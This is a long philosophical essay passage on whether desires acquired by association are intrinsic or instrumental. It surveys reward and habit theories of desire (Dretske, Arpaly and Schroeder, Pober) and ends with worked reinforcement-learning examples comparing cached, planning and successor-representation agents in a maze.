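Papineau and Railton both expect an acquired desire to weaken if the reward stops coming. Gay and Mill thought the miser's desire could last, and in *Personality* (1937) the American psychologist Gordon Allport treated lasting desires of this sort as central to adult life. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, which he called functional autonomy. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn his living and comes to love the sea. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever.

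The banker is a weaker counterexample to Papineau than he appears. The animal's desire to pass the rock fades because the animal keeps passing the rock and finding no food. The banker has been working in a bank, not going to sea and coming home disappointed, so his desire has had no chance to fade. To find out whether it sustains itself, he would have to go back to sea repeatedly and get nothing from it.

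In fact he would probably get something from it, such as company, fresh air and the exercise of an old skill. Allport also described craftsmen who take care over their work when their income no longer depends on it, and they presumably enjoy doing the work well. Mill had noticed that power and fame likewise bring some immediate pleasure as well as helping people get other things they want. A desire for a means can therefore outlast the original reward if the means comes to offer rewards of its own. Railton's account would predict this, because the expectation of benefit keeps being met.

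The miser is harder to explain this way, because coins offer so little in themselves. He handles them every day without ever getting the things he once wanted them for, and that kind of experience should make his desire fade.

The miser may still believe that the money would buy him food and shelter in an emergency. If so, his desire is reasoned, though overcautious, and his case is not evidence about association. A better test would be a miser shipwrecked on an island with his chest of coins, who knows that nobody will ever rescue him. If he stopped counting the coins immediately, his desire had depended on believing that they could buy him things. If he kept counting for some weeks and gradually lost interest, his desire behaved like the animal's desire to pass the rock. He would be the kind of miser Gay and Mill seem to have had in mind only if he never lost interest.

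Gay mentions the "fantastical pleasure" of having money. If that pleasure is all the miser now expects, he gets it whenever he opens his money chest, so he is never disappointed. But this pleasure came from association, so Gay would still have to explain why it does not fade.

Mill offers a different explanation later in his chapter, though he does not apply it to misers. He distinguishes desire from will, and says that a person who has pursued something for long enough may go on pursuing it from habit. Sometimes we come to desire a thing only because we will it. A miser with very little desire for money left might keep hoarding in this way, and his behaviour would look the same to others.

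The addicts in Railton's chapter are better evidence than the banker that acquired wants can persist. They take the drug, get no euphoria from it, and still crave it, whereas the banker has had no such disappointment. Railton regards this as a breakdown in which feeling no longer regulates motivation as it normally does. He may well be right, but this makes his theory harder to test, because he could describe any desire that fails to fade as a malfunction. The example also gives Allport little support, because he was describing healthy adult interests, such as love of the sea, and a drug that acts directly on the brain is a poor model for those.

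None of these cases shows that an ordinary acquired desire can survive repeated disappointment. Stories about misers and sailors rarely establish whether any reward still follows, whereas experimenters can control this in laboratory studies of conditioned reinforcement.

### Intrinsic, instrumental or a third kind

How long an associative desire lasts does not show whether it is intrinsic. People often lose intrinsic desires, as when a child stops caring about dinosaurs. An instrumental desire can last a lifetime if the person keeps wanting the end and believing that the means will achieve it.

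The animal's desire to pass the rock depends on food, both to arise and to last, and this is the case for calling it instrumental. But a desire can depend on something without being for the sake of it. A woman may stop loving a friend who turns cruel, although she never loved him as a means to being treated kindly. In the same way, food may sustain the animal's desire without the animal wanting to pass the rock in order to get food. The desire also persists for a time after the animal learns that the food has gone, whereas an ordinary instrumental desire should vanish at once.

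The animal's desire can be called intrinsic because the animal need not have any further goal in mind. The primate also has to want apples as such if the same desire is to serve both hunger and fear. But when we say that a person loves the sea for its own sake, we usually mean both that they have no further purpose in mind and that they would go on loving it if it stopped being useful. The animal's desire doesn't meet the second condition, because it disappears once passing the rock has repeatedly led to nothing.

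We could therefore recognise a third kind of desire, which aims at nothing beyond its object but whose strength depends on a later reward. In any single choice it would work like an intrinsic desire. Over many trips its strength would change with the reward, roughly as an instrumental desire changes with a belief, but more slowly. Whether it deserves a separate name depends on the purpose of the classification. We can treat the desire as intrinsic to predict which way the animal will turn at the fork on its next trip, but to predict what it will do a month after the food has gone, we need to know what sustained the desire.

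A desire of this third kind could also become intrinsic. The young sailor's fondness for the sea may at first depend on his wages, and might fade within a few voyages if they stopped. As he comes to enjoy the sea in other ways, the wages matter less, and eventually he would sail without them. There may be no particular voyage on which he began to love the sea for its own sake.

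## Whether a learned pull is a desire, and for what

Asking whether the animal's desire to pass the rock is intrinsic or instrumental assumes that it has such a desire. A sceptic can reply that the food has only trained the animal to head for the rock. On this view, the animal doesn't want the rock, and it may not be going there because it wants food either.

### Habits without values

Many psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century explained learned behaviour with stimulus-response theory, which holds that a reward such as food strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it. On this theory, the animal need not store the information that food followed its action, and the food matters only because it helped to create the link.

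The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that such links grow stronger when something satisfying follows the response (his law of effect) and also simply through use (his law of exercise). Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, based a computer model of habit on the law of exercise. The model strengthens whatever actions the agent has taken recently and keeps no record of how they turned out.

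In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a model in which a habit system favours actions the agent has often taken, while a separate system learns how valuable each action is. The agent's choices reflect a weighted mixture of the two. In one simulation, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The value system soon came to favour B. The habit system kept favouring A, because the agent had mostly been choosing it, and switched only much later, once the agent was choosing B consistently. The habit system learns from every past action, including those taken for a reward, so behaviour that began as a search for food can become mere repetition.

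In The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019), Shenhav explains that if habits depended on values, relearning how good the outcome is should be enough to break one, but otherwise the person has to relearn the behaviour itself.

Many researchers instead treat habits as a product of model-free learning. A model-free learner stores numbers, called cached values, for how good a state or action has proved, with no record of why. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* explains that a model-free agent chooses by expected long-run value, not by whether an action serves its current needs. This looks rather like habit, but Miller and colleagues class model-free learning with model-based planning, which works out consequences from a model of what leads to what. They do so because both represent how much reward to expect. They add that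 the two recruit largely overlapping brain circuits, which have more in common with the circuits for goal-directed action than with those for habit.

If they are right, the sceptic has treated two possibilities as one. The animal might go past the rock because it has gone that way many times before, or because the rock has a high cached value. The animal clearly acts without wanting anything only in the first case.

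People seem to form habits by repetition alone. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that the more often people made a response during training, the stronger their habit was afterwards, and that habits of this kind had little relation to value-based measures of habit. But someone can have a habit and a desire at once. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) analysed data on action slips, in which people do the usual thing when they meant to do something else. They found that habitual responses arise whatever a person's goals are, though people can also perform them in pursuit of a goal. So even if the animal has a habit of passing the rock, it may also want to pass it.

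Repetition also can't explain every effect the rock has on the animal's behaviour. Suppose the animal has turned left and right at the fork equally often, and seeing the rock after left turns now makes it turn left more. Repetition alone would not favour the left. The sceptic has to return to the law of effect, and will add that being reinforced by the rock is still not the same as desiring it. Several philosophers disagree, because they think this power to strengthen behaviour distinguishes the things an animal wants from the things it doesn't.

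### Radioman

The philosopher Warren Quinn gave one reason to look beyond behaviour in 1993, when he imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across. The man, whom philosophers call Radioman, gets no pleasure from turning radios on and can give no reason for wanting to. As Pober (2024) notes in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Radioman doesn't seem to want to turn on radios, yet the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about implies that he does.

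A reference to belief was enough to keep the woman who stutters from counting as wanting to stutter, but it doesn't help with Radioman, because he may know which knob turns on the radio and turn it for that reason.

It is less clear what the case shows about animals. Radioman seems so odd partly because he is an adult who can find nothing to say in favour of what he does. No animal can say anything in favour of what it does, so its silence is no evidence either way. The animal may also enjoy reaching the rock, whereas the case rules out any enjoyment for Radioman. The case does show that we can't infer a desire for the rock just from the animal reliably going there.

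### The result that reinforced the behaviour

The philosopher Fred Dretske tied desire to learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces the theory with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop triggers the heater, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired it that way. Dretske calls the drop a triggering cause and the wiring-up a structuring cause. He thinks beliefs and desires explain behaviour by explaining how it came to be wired in.

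In an animal, learning connects brain states to movements. Suppose a brain state indicates that the animal has reached a fork, and turning left there leads to a certain result. If the animal tends to connect that state with turning left when the result follows, Dretske identifies this tendency with a desire for the result. On his view, an animal wants whatever result reinforces its behaviour.

In the landmark case, this theory allows for a desire for food and a desire for the rock. Food reinforced the walk past the rock, so the walk reflects a desire for food. But the rock can now reward new behaviour, and the animal may learn to turn left because turning left brings the rock into view. If an experimenter removed the food before the animal first turned left, the rock would be what reinforced the turn, so the animal would want the rock too. If food still followed, it might be hard to tell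 whether the food or the rock had reinforced the turn, though the rock would be more likely if the food came much later.

Ludwig objects that Dretske turns every explanation by desire into a claim about someone's learning history. If you found out that a man had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain his actions by what he believed and wanted, although he had almost no learning history.

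Ludwig also points out that no belief goes with just one kind of behaviour. A woman who believes that you have insulted her may insult you back, hit you, quietly plot your downfall or do nothing at all, depending on what else she believes and wants. This argument concerns Dretske's theory of belief, but Ludwig says that similar criticisms apply to Dretske's theory of desire. An animal that wants food may climb, dig or swim to get it, and may be doing so for the first time. A tendency to connect one brain state with one movement would not explain this. The objection is serious for a general theory of why people act, but weaker in the landmark case, where the behaviour may be no more than a few trained movements.

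Ludwig's other point, that the tendencies Dretske calls desires respond only to stimuli at the animal's own body, causes more trouble there. Strictly speaking, the taste of the food reinforces the walk, so the theory seems to imply that the animal wants a taste and has never wanted food. Dretske could answer that the taste matters because it has usually come with food. But the sight of the rock has usually come with food too, so by the same reasoning the desire for the rock would be a desire for food. Dretske needs a principled way to decide which of the things that regularly occur together the animal wants.

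### Treating something as a reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed a related theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire something intrinsically is to treat it as a reward. They use "reward" in a technical sense to mean whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, such as the kind that leads a student to speak up more in class.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. As his partner approaches, he takes a matching step back. His partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, on their theory he wanted the smile, probably because it showed his partner's approval, which he wants for its own sake. He presumably wants approval even when asleep, when his brain is sending no such signal. They therefore identify the desire with a lasting feature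 of how his reward system is organised. Pober compares it to a light bulb that will come on when someone presses the switch.

Arpaly and Schroeder start from the familiar effects of desire, above all intentional action, and look for whatever in the brain produces them, rather than trying to say what people mean by "desire". They identify this cause with the reward system, which Schroeder locates in the brain's dopamine circuits. Neuroscientists dispute whether those circuits compute reward, so this part of the theory could change. One surprising result of the method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, is that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way.

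On this theory, Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, because a disposition to act is not enough. But Pober mentions a modified Radioman whose brain sends the right learning signal whenever he turns on a radio, though he still feels nothing and sees no point in it. The theory seems to imply that this man does want to turn on radios. Anyone who thought the original Radioman had no desire because he took no pleasure in radios will probably think the same of this one. A defender can say that we are learning something surprising about desire, as sometimes happens when science investigates a familiar thing, but the case shows how heavily the theory relies on a single mark of desire.

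Arpaly and Schroeder write that instrumental desires "do not appear to have interesting lives of their own". On their theory, a person has an instrumental desire because of an intrinsic desire and a belief. So if the animal doesn't believe that passing the rock leads to food, it can't want to pass the rock instrumentally. It must either want to pass it intrinsically or not want to pass it at all.

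To compute prediction errors, the reward system tracks both the reward the animal is receiving now and the reward it can expect soon. The sight of the rock raises the expected reward without adding to the received reward. As Pober reads them, Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part of the system that registers received reward. If so, the animal wants only the food, and the rock merely signals that food is near.

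But Schroeder also thinks that a child can come to want its mother's presence intrinsically because her presence has so often come before relief. On Pober's reading, this requires the child's reward system to start registering her presence as a reward in its own right, and not just as a sign that relief is coming. If that can happen with a mother, it could presumably happen with a rock that is often paired with food. The rock might come to be desired intrinsically, but the pairing alone doesn't show that it has. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore need an account of how a signal becomes a reward.

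### Frog legs and Milky Ways

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong ones. He argues that desires belong to the part of the system that predicts reward.

He begins with two characters. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and she loves them. From then on she orders them whenever she can. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child and buys one on a whim. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

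Marge's reward system predicted no reward from frog legs but received one, while Homer's predicted a reward from a Milky Way and received none. If what we desire is whatever turns out to be rewarding, Marge had wanted frog legs all along, and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober finds this hard to believe. It seems much more natural to say that Homer really wanted the Milky Way, and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them.

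Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge had always wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that a Milky Way would still provide it. On this view, both characters had desires they couldn't describe correctly, which is common. Pober concedes that this reply is available, but says that it leaves out the desires we thought we were talking about. He is right that it leaves something out, because if a friend had asked Homer in the shop what he wanted, "a Milky Way" would have been a true answer.

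On Pober's theory, to desire something is to expect, through one's reward system, that it will be rewarding. This expectation differs from a belief. Homer's mouth waters, which is a sign that he has the expectation, and it might have watered even if he had read that the recipe had changed for the worse. Homer's lasting desire is a readiness to respond to signs of the thing he wants.

Pober illustrates this with an experiment by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first they pressed both levers rather erratically, and their dopamine neurons became more active when they received the juice, before they drank it. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the neurons became more active when the light blinked. Pober suggests that the monkeys had probably tasted juice before, so even in the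 early trials the sight of it predicted a drink. On his theory, a monkey wants juice if its reward system responds in this way to signs of juice.

The theory implies that the animal in the landmark example wants food, and that its response to seeing the rock is part of what this desire consists in. Pober warns against treating such a cue as the object of an instrumental desire, because it is more like an indicator of a desire the animal already has. He adds in a note that a cue can become intrinsically desired, and cites Railton on how this might happen.

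This answer assumes that the animal's brain connects the rock with food. Pober requires a real association between the cue and the thing it predicts. But an animal might store only a cached value for the rock, and nothing about food. It would respond just as eagerly, yet Pober's definition gives no clear reason to say that it wants food. We could say that it wants the rock, or that it is drawn to the rock without wanting anything in particular. We can't tell the two kinds of animal apart by watching them hurry down the path, though experiments that change the value of the food may help.

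Pober's theory is also hard to reconcile with Papineau's explanation of how a primate that learned to shake trees when hungry could use the skill against a predator. That explanation requires the primate to want apples themselves, not just the meal or safety they signal. If animals transfer skills in this way, Pober has reason to think that they quite often come to desire cues.

Pober's main argument against Arpaly and Schroeder is that desires move us to get things, so they have to be active before we get them. The part of the reward system that registers received reward can respond to juice only once it arrives, after the monkey has pressed the lever. The part that predicts reward becomes active when the light blinks, in time to cause the action. Arpaly and Schroeder are concerned with lasting desires, not momentary ones, but Pober argues that a momentary desire is just a lasting desire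 in its active state. If the momentary desire to press the lever belongs to the predicting part, the lasting desire must belong there too.

Arpaly and Schroeder might question the last step. A man with a peanut allergy has learned to avoid peanuts because of the allergy, even though it is active only when he eats one. A monkey's taste for juice might similarly explain why it presses the lever, by explaining why it learned to expect something good. But the man's expectation of what a biscuit would do to him moves him to refuse it, and we wouldn't call the allergy his motive. So the timing argument does give Pober an advantage, at least if a desire has to be the state that moves someone to act.

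### Whether a desire can be a prediction

Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the idea that desires are predictions of reward, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Philosophers often compare beliefs to statements and desires to commands. A statement is false if the world doesn't match it, but a command isn't false if someone disobeys it.

Pober replies by separating what a state represents from how we use it, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Bence Nanay. Suppose he believes it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. The two states represent the same thing, and the day will either match it or not. They differ in how he should use them. If he wakes up to grey skies, he should give up the belief but has no such reason to give up the desire. If he had a machine for controlling the weather, he should use it, and since he doesn't, he can be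 sad about the clouds. So a desire can have the content of a prediction, as long as we don't treat it as we treat a belief about the future. This reply is harder for Schroeder to resist because he holds that desires and beliefs get their content from the same capacities for representation.

The reply deals with the objection as Arpaly and Schroeder put it, but the reward system's predictions do behave rather like beliefs. When a reward turns out smaller than expected, the system lowers its estimate. After a few more Milky Ways, Homer's mouth will probably stop watering. Pober could answer that finding he has no Milky Way would end Homer's belief that he has one, but not his desire for one. The evidence lowers only his estimate of how rewarding it would be to eat one. This seems right, but it means one state guides Homer's actions as a desire does and changes with evidence as a belief does.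 Philosophers call states that combine these roles "besires" and disagree about whether any exist. Railton, who thinks experience can correct desires, would probably find the combination less troubling than Arpaly and Schroeder do.

### Addiction and blame

The choice between the two reward theories affects how much we should blame addicts for what they do. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the praise or blame we deserve for an action depends on the intrinsic desires it comes from. They also think that addictive drugs flood the reward system with dopamine and cause it to repeatedly overestimate how rewarding the drug will be.

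Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking the drug gives an addict a reward of 4, but his reward system predicts 10. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, his desire for the drug has a strength of 4, and the other 6 is an extra push that does not come from his desires. If he steals from his sister to buy the drug, the theft shows less about what he cares about than it would if his desire had a strength of 10. He still deserves some blame, because he does want the drug, but he deserves less.

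Pober's theory removes this excuse. If desires are predictions of reward, the addict has a desire with a strength of 10, and the theft comes from it. Pober does not conclude that addicts are fully to blame. He thinks there are probably other reasons to blame them less, and he takes no position on whether Arpaly and Schroeder are right about responsibility in general.

The excuse may also apply to too many cases. Homer's reward system overestimated the Milky Way too. If he had pushed past a child to reach the last one in the shop, a mistaken prediction would have been part of what moved him, but few people would blame him less for that. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Homer will soon learn from his disappointment, whereas the addict's system keeps making the same mistake. But this difference suggests that the addict is excused because he can't correct the prediction, and not simply because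 the prediction is no part of his desires.

Both sides of this dispute assume that addiction distorts predictions, but neuroscientists disagree about whether it does. A 2025 article on the American Philosophical Association's blog describes two leading theories. On the prediction error theory, drugs interfere with learning, so that the learned value of taking them keeps rising. On the incentive sensitization theory, drugs strengthen motivation that is already there. Arpaly, Schroeder and Pober all rely on findings by Berridge and Terry Robinson, who don't interpret the brain systems involved as computing expected and received reward. Pober acknowledges that he is translating their results into other terms. If incentive sensitization is correct, the extra push may not be a prediction. Then it would not be part of the addict's desires on Pober's theory either, and the excuse would be available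 again.

Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, would describe the push as itself a desire. They think that drugs artificially boost dopamine and so give addicts an intrinsic desire for the drug, which can persist after withdrawal ends and even when the addict believes the drug is worthless. But they don't think addicts have to act on this desire. Addicts often respond to incentives in ordinary ways, and most recover by their mid-thirties, many with little help. On this view, the addict who steals from his sister is acting on his own desire, and the case for blaming him less depends on how hard that desire was to resist.

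## How the two kinds of desire predict different choices

Whatever we call the animal's attraction to the rock, its source can affect what the animal chooses. A desire learned by association and a desire reached by reasoning can lead to the same choice on a thousand trips, then to different choices once something changes. A small numerical example shows when this happens.

An animal can take one of two passages. The left passage leads through a lit room to juice, which is worth 10 to the animal. The right passage leads to a food pellet worth 6. The lit room, like the rock, is worth nothing in itself.

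### Two rules for valuing a choice

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out the mathematics of both approaches. A model-free learner can update its cached values with the temporal-difference rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent is leaving, s′ is the state it enters next, and r is the reward it receives on this step. V(s) is the cached value of s, an estimate of all the reward still to come from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later reward, with 1 giving it full weight. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves its estimate on each update. The arrow means that the new estimate replaces the old one, and the expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error.

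A planner stores no such values. It works out the value of an action when it has to choose, and in its simplest form the rule is:

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Q(a) is the value of action a, and o is a possible outcome. P(o | a) is the probability that a leads to o, and U(o) is how much the agent values o now. The sign Σ means that the agent adds up P(o | a) × U(o) for all the outcomes. If juice is worth 10, and going left leads to juice nine times in ten and otherwise to nothing, the value of going left is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. When an outcome leads to further choices, the agent first works out that outcome's value in the same way, assuming that it will choose the best action each time.

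The planner's rule calculates a reasoned desire from P, the means-end belief, and U, the desire for the end. The temporal-difference rule doesn't store P and U separately. A cached value of 10 might come from a certainty of juice worth 10 or a 50% chance of juice worth 20, and an agent that has stored only the 10 cannot tell which.

### Learning the way to the juice

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let all cached values start at 0. We can treat being in the left-hand passage as a state whose value is the value of going left. The experimenter closes the right-hand passage for now, so the animal has to go left.

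On the first trip, the animal walks from the passage into the room. It receives nothing and expects nothing, so the value of going left stays at 0. Then it gets the juice. The prediction error is 10, and the room's value rises by half of that, to 5. On the second trip, the animal enters a room that is now worth 5, so the value of going left rises to 2.5. The juice then raises the room's value to 7.5.

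| Trip | Value of the room | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 6.875 |

Value moves backwards from the juice to the room, and from the room to the turn at the fork. The value of going left exceeds the pellet's 6 only on the fourth trip. If the right-hand passage had been open and the animal had already learned the pellet's value, it would never have discovered the juice by always choosing the option with the higher value. A cached learner therefore has to try options that look worse. A planner needs much less experience, because it could learn from a single trip that the left-hand passage leads to the room and the room leads to juice.

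### When the juice becomes worthless

After many more trips, the room and the left turn are both worth 10. The experimenter then gives the animal juice in its home cage and makes it ill, which reduces the value of juice to 0. Back at the fork, the planner multiplies a probability of 1 by a value of 0, compares the result with 6, and goes right.

The cached learner goes left because what happened in the cage did not change its stored values for the room or the turn. On its first trip back, it enters the room, which still has a value of 10, so there is no prediction error and going left keeps its value of 10. It then reaches the juice, and the room's value drops to 5. The value of going left falls to 7.5 on the second trip and to 5 on the third. The pellet is now the better option, so the animal goes right on the fourth trip.

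The number of wasted trips depends on the other values. If the pellet were worth only 1, the animal would make seven wasted trips instead of three. A faster learner would switch sooner, but even with α at 1 it would go left twice, because the first trip lowers only the value of the room and the second lowers the value of the turn. This is why Russek and colleagues regard the difference as one of kind, not learning speed. Unlike a purely cached learner, a planner can choose correctly without further trips. Real animals sometimes behave like planners and sometimes like cached learners.

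When the cached learner switches, going left still has a value of 5 and the room a value of 1.25. The animal no longer goes there, so it has no more disappointments and neither value changes. If the pellet's value later fell to 4, the animal would go back to the left-hand passage, although it has had three chances to learn that nothing good is there. Allport's banker, who gave up the sea, may be in a similar position.

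In the example, the room's own reward is 0 throughout, and its value of 10 is all expected value. Haas defends a theory on which desiring something is attributing either reward or expected value to it, without necessarily being aware of doing so. She argues that this theory, unlike the reward theory, covers instrumental desires. On her theory, the animal wants the room as a means. By Hume's standard, though, it does not want the room merely as a means, because it still wants the room after the juice has become worthless. Haas could reply that the animal's estimate is out of date, as a belief can be. That seems fair, though the estimate can be out of date even in an animal that would refuse the juice if offered it.

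### Planning a route to a cached goal

An agent can combine the two kinds of desire. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning*, describe artificial systems that simulate a few steps ahead and then use cached values for everything after that. At the fork, such an agent works out that the left-hand passage leads to the room, then looks up the room's value without considering what lies beyond it.

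Suppose a locked door blocks the left-hand passage, and the animal knows of a tunnel that comes out in the room but has never used it to get there. The purely cached learner has no useful value stored for the tunnel. The mixed agent sees that the tunnel leads to the room and takes it on the first attempt. But if the juice becomes worthless, the mixed agent will still seek the room, and with the numbers above it makes one wasted trip, compared with three for the cached learner and none for the planner. It recalculates the value of each route from the value of the room, so it can give up the route once one disappointing visit has lowered the room's value to 5.

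The mixed agent is probably the best model of an associative desire in the full sense. It represents the room as something to reach and will find new ways of reaching it, but it came to value the room by association. Its desire to enter the tunnel is reasoned, based on an associative desire for the room. Someone who saw only the detour could easily conclude that the animal was reasoning about how to get juice.

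*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, gives a good reason for an agent to choose goals by association and plan how to reach them by reasoning. There are too many possible goals to consider one by one, so the agent can favor those that have been rewarding in the past. A journalist, for example, can rely on the fact that getting interviews has usually been a good goal. She still has to plan how to get each one, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident. Some experiments suggest that rewards can reinforce people's goals in this way.

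Keramati's group used a three-step game to test whether people plan only a limited number of steps ahead. According to Kool and colleagues, the players seemed to plan as far as the second step and rely on cached values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on cached values for both the second and third steps. So the same person may treat something as a means when they have time to think, and as a goal when they don't.

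### Four changes that tell them apart

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain that psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit by whether the behaviour responds to the agent's present needs, to the outcome, and to the connection between the action and the outcome. The table below applies these criteria to three cases at the fork: a habit of turning left, the mixed agent's associative desire for the room, and a reasoned desire for the room purely as a way to get juice.

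In the third row, the experimenter reverses the effect of entering the room, so going in now cancels the juice and waiting outside brings it. The animal learns this by watching another animal. In the last row, the animal learned the route when thirsty and is now hungry for the first time. Juice is worth only 2 to it, and the pellet is worth 9.

| Change | Habit | Associative desire | Reasoned desire |
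|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless outcome | Turns left as before | Goes to the room until disappointing visits lower its value | Stops going at once |
| Blocked route | Heads for the locked door | Takes another known way to the room | Takes another known way to the juice, through the room only if necessary |
| Reversed cause | Turns left as before | Enters the room until disappointing visits lower its value | Waits outside |
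| New need | Turns left as before | Goes to the room | Goes right, to the pellet |

The first two rows have to be used together. Making the juice worthless distinguishes the reasoned desire from the other two, but an animal that keeps going left might have either a habit or an associative desire. Blocking the route distinguishes the habit from both desires, but doesn't show which desire the animal has. The clearest sign of an associative desire would be an animal that finds a new way to the room even after the juice has become worthless.

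Repeated disappointment should also help distinguish a habit from an associative desire. Each empty visit lowers the room's cached value, but strengthens the habit if habits grow by repetition alone.

People can switch from acting on one kind of desire to acting on the other within a minute. Wood and colleagues discuss a professor who walks out of habit towards the entrance he has used for years, although he knows that it is closed for renovations. When he realises his mistake, he heads for a door that is still open. This shows that he also had a goal, which the habit had been serving. Someone who stopped watching before he changed course would have missed that goal.

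Only the row about causes tests whether the animal gains a positive reason to stay out of the room, beyond losing interest in going in. The animal with the associative desire learns from its own visits that the room has become disappointing, and it eventually loses interest. To learn that staying out brings juice, it would also have to happen to wait outside and get the juice, probably more than once. The animal with the reasoned desire has a positive reason to stay out as soon as it understands the new arrangement.

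The prediction about new needs depends on the animal's training. An animal that had often made the trip hungry, and often made it thirsty, could store a separate value for the room in each condition, and these cached values would guide it quite well. Niv, Joel and Dayan propose in *A normative perspective on motivation* that habits can direct an animal properly only under the needs it had during training. A new need may still make the animal perform its old habits with more energy, whether or not they help. An associative desire can guide the animal better if the new need happens to arouse it, as fear arouses the desire for apples in Papineau's primate. But the primate is lucky that apples help against predators as well as hunger, whereas a reasoner could work this out.

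### What caching saves

Planners choose better in every row of the table, but an agent may still rely on cached values because planning can require much more computation. A maze with ten successive forks, each offering two turns, has 1,024 possible routes. A cached learner only compares two numbers at each fork, however long the maze is. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* gives the example of chess, in which even the best supercomputers cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game.

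Kool and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning time and decision time. Caching makes learning slow and deciding fast, while planning does the reverse, provided the agent can learn a good model efficiently. Someone who drives home the usual way has almost nothing to decide. But if their partner has asked them to buy toilet paper, they need to plan a route past a shop, and taking the usual way home would be a mistake.

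People seem to plan mostly when planning is worth the effort. Kool's group used two versions of a game in which players make two choices in a row to win money. Planning earned players more in the newer version but made no difference to earnings in the older one. When the experimenters multiplied the rewards by five on some trials, players of the newer version planned more on those trials, but players of the older version did not. If high stakes alone made people think harder, both groups should have planned more, so the result suggests that people had learned, at least roughly, what planning was worth in their game.

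An agent can also do some of its thinking in advance. In Dyna, a design the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent uses spare time to imagine experiences and update its cached values from them. After the juice becomes worthless, three imagined trips to the left would lower the value of going left from 10 to 5. The animal would then go right on its next real visit to the fork, as a planner would.

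There is some evidence that people revise cached values before they face a choice. In an experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, people learned the parts of a two-step problem separately, and the later part gave them a reason to change their first choice. They were more likely to change it if they had a short rest before the final test. A distracting task reduced the change if they did it while learning the later part, but not if they did it during the final test. If they had been planning at the moment of choice, distraction during the test should have reduced the change, so they had probably revised their cached values beforehand. A desire can therefore rely on a cached value when someone acts, even if that value came from earlier thinking about consequences.

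### Stored predictions of what follows

Another method lies between caching and planning. An agent with a successor representation stores predictions of how often it will find itself in each later state, and stores the reward of each state separately. It then calculates:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × w(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent expects after starting from s, with later visits counting for less if γ is below 1. To find the value of s, the agent multiplies M(s, s′) by w(s′), the stored reward for s′, and adds up the results for all the states. From the left-hand passage, it expects one visit to the room, one to the juice and none to the pellet, so the value of going left is 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10.

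Once this agent learns that juice is worth 0, the value of going left also becomes 0, so it goes right on its next trip. It can switch without planning the route because it has already stored the prediction that going left ends in juice.

The successor agent does worse when the connections change. Suppose the juice is still good, but the experimenter carries the animal directly into the lit room several times, and the far door now opens onto an empty cupboard. The successor agent learns that juice no longer follows the room. But its prediction for the left-hand passage still includes the juice, because it has not walked from the passage to the cupboard, so it goes left. A planner would connect the two steps and go right. The mixed agent would also go right, because the visits to the room have lowered the room's cached value. The mixed agent therefore adjusts at once to the empty cupboard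 but not to the worthless juice, and the successor agent does the reverse.

The successor agent can also overlook a new reward. Suppose the lit room has a side door that the animal has never used, and the door leads to a treat worth 20. The experimenter puts the animal down beside the treat, so it learns what is there. Its stored prediction from the left-hand passage is still zero visits to the treat, so the treat adds 0 × 20 = 0 to the value of going left. The predictions depend on the agent's usual behavior, so they are a poor guide to the results of acting differently. They also take more memory than cached values. With 100 states, Russek and colleagues' formula gives 10,000 predictions, compared with 100 cached values.

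Such an agent does not fit neatly into either category. It combines information about what follows what with how much it values the juice now, so its desire to go left passes the test of the worthless outcome, as a reasoned desire would. But it cannot combine the same information with news about the door, as someone with an ordinary means-end belief could. Papineau and Heyes recommended asking which inferences each mechanism allows, which is a much better question about this agent than whether it reasons.

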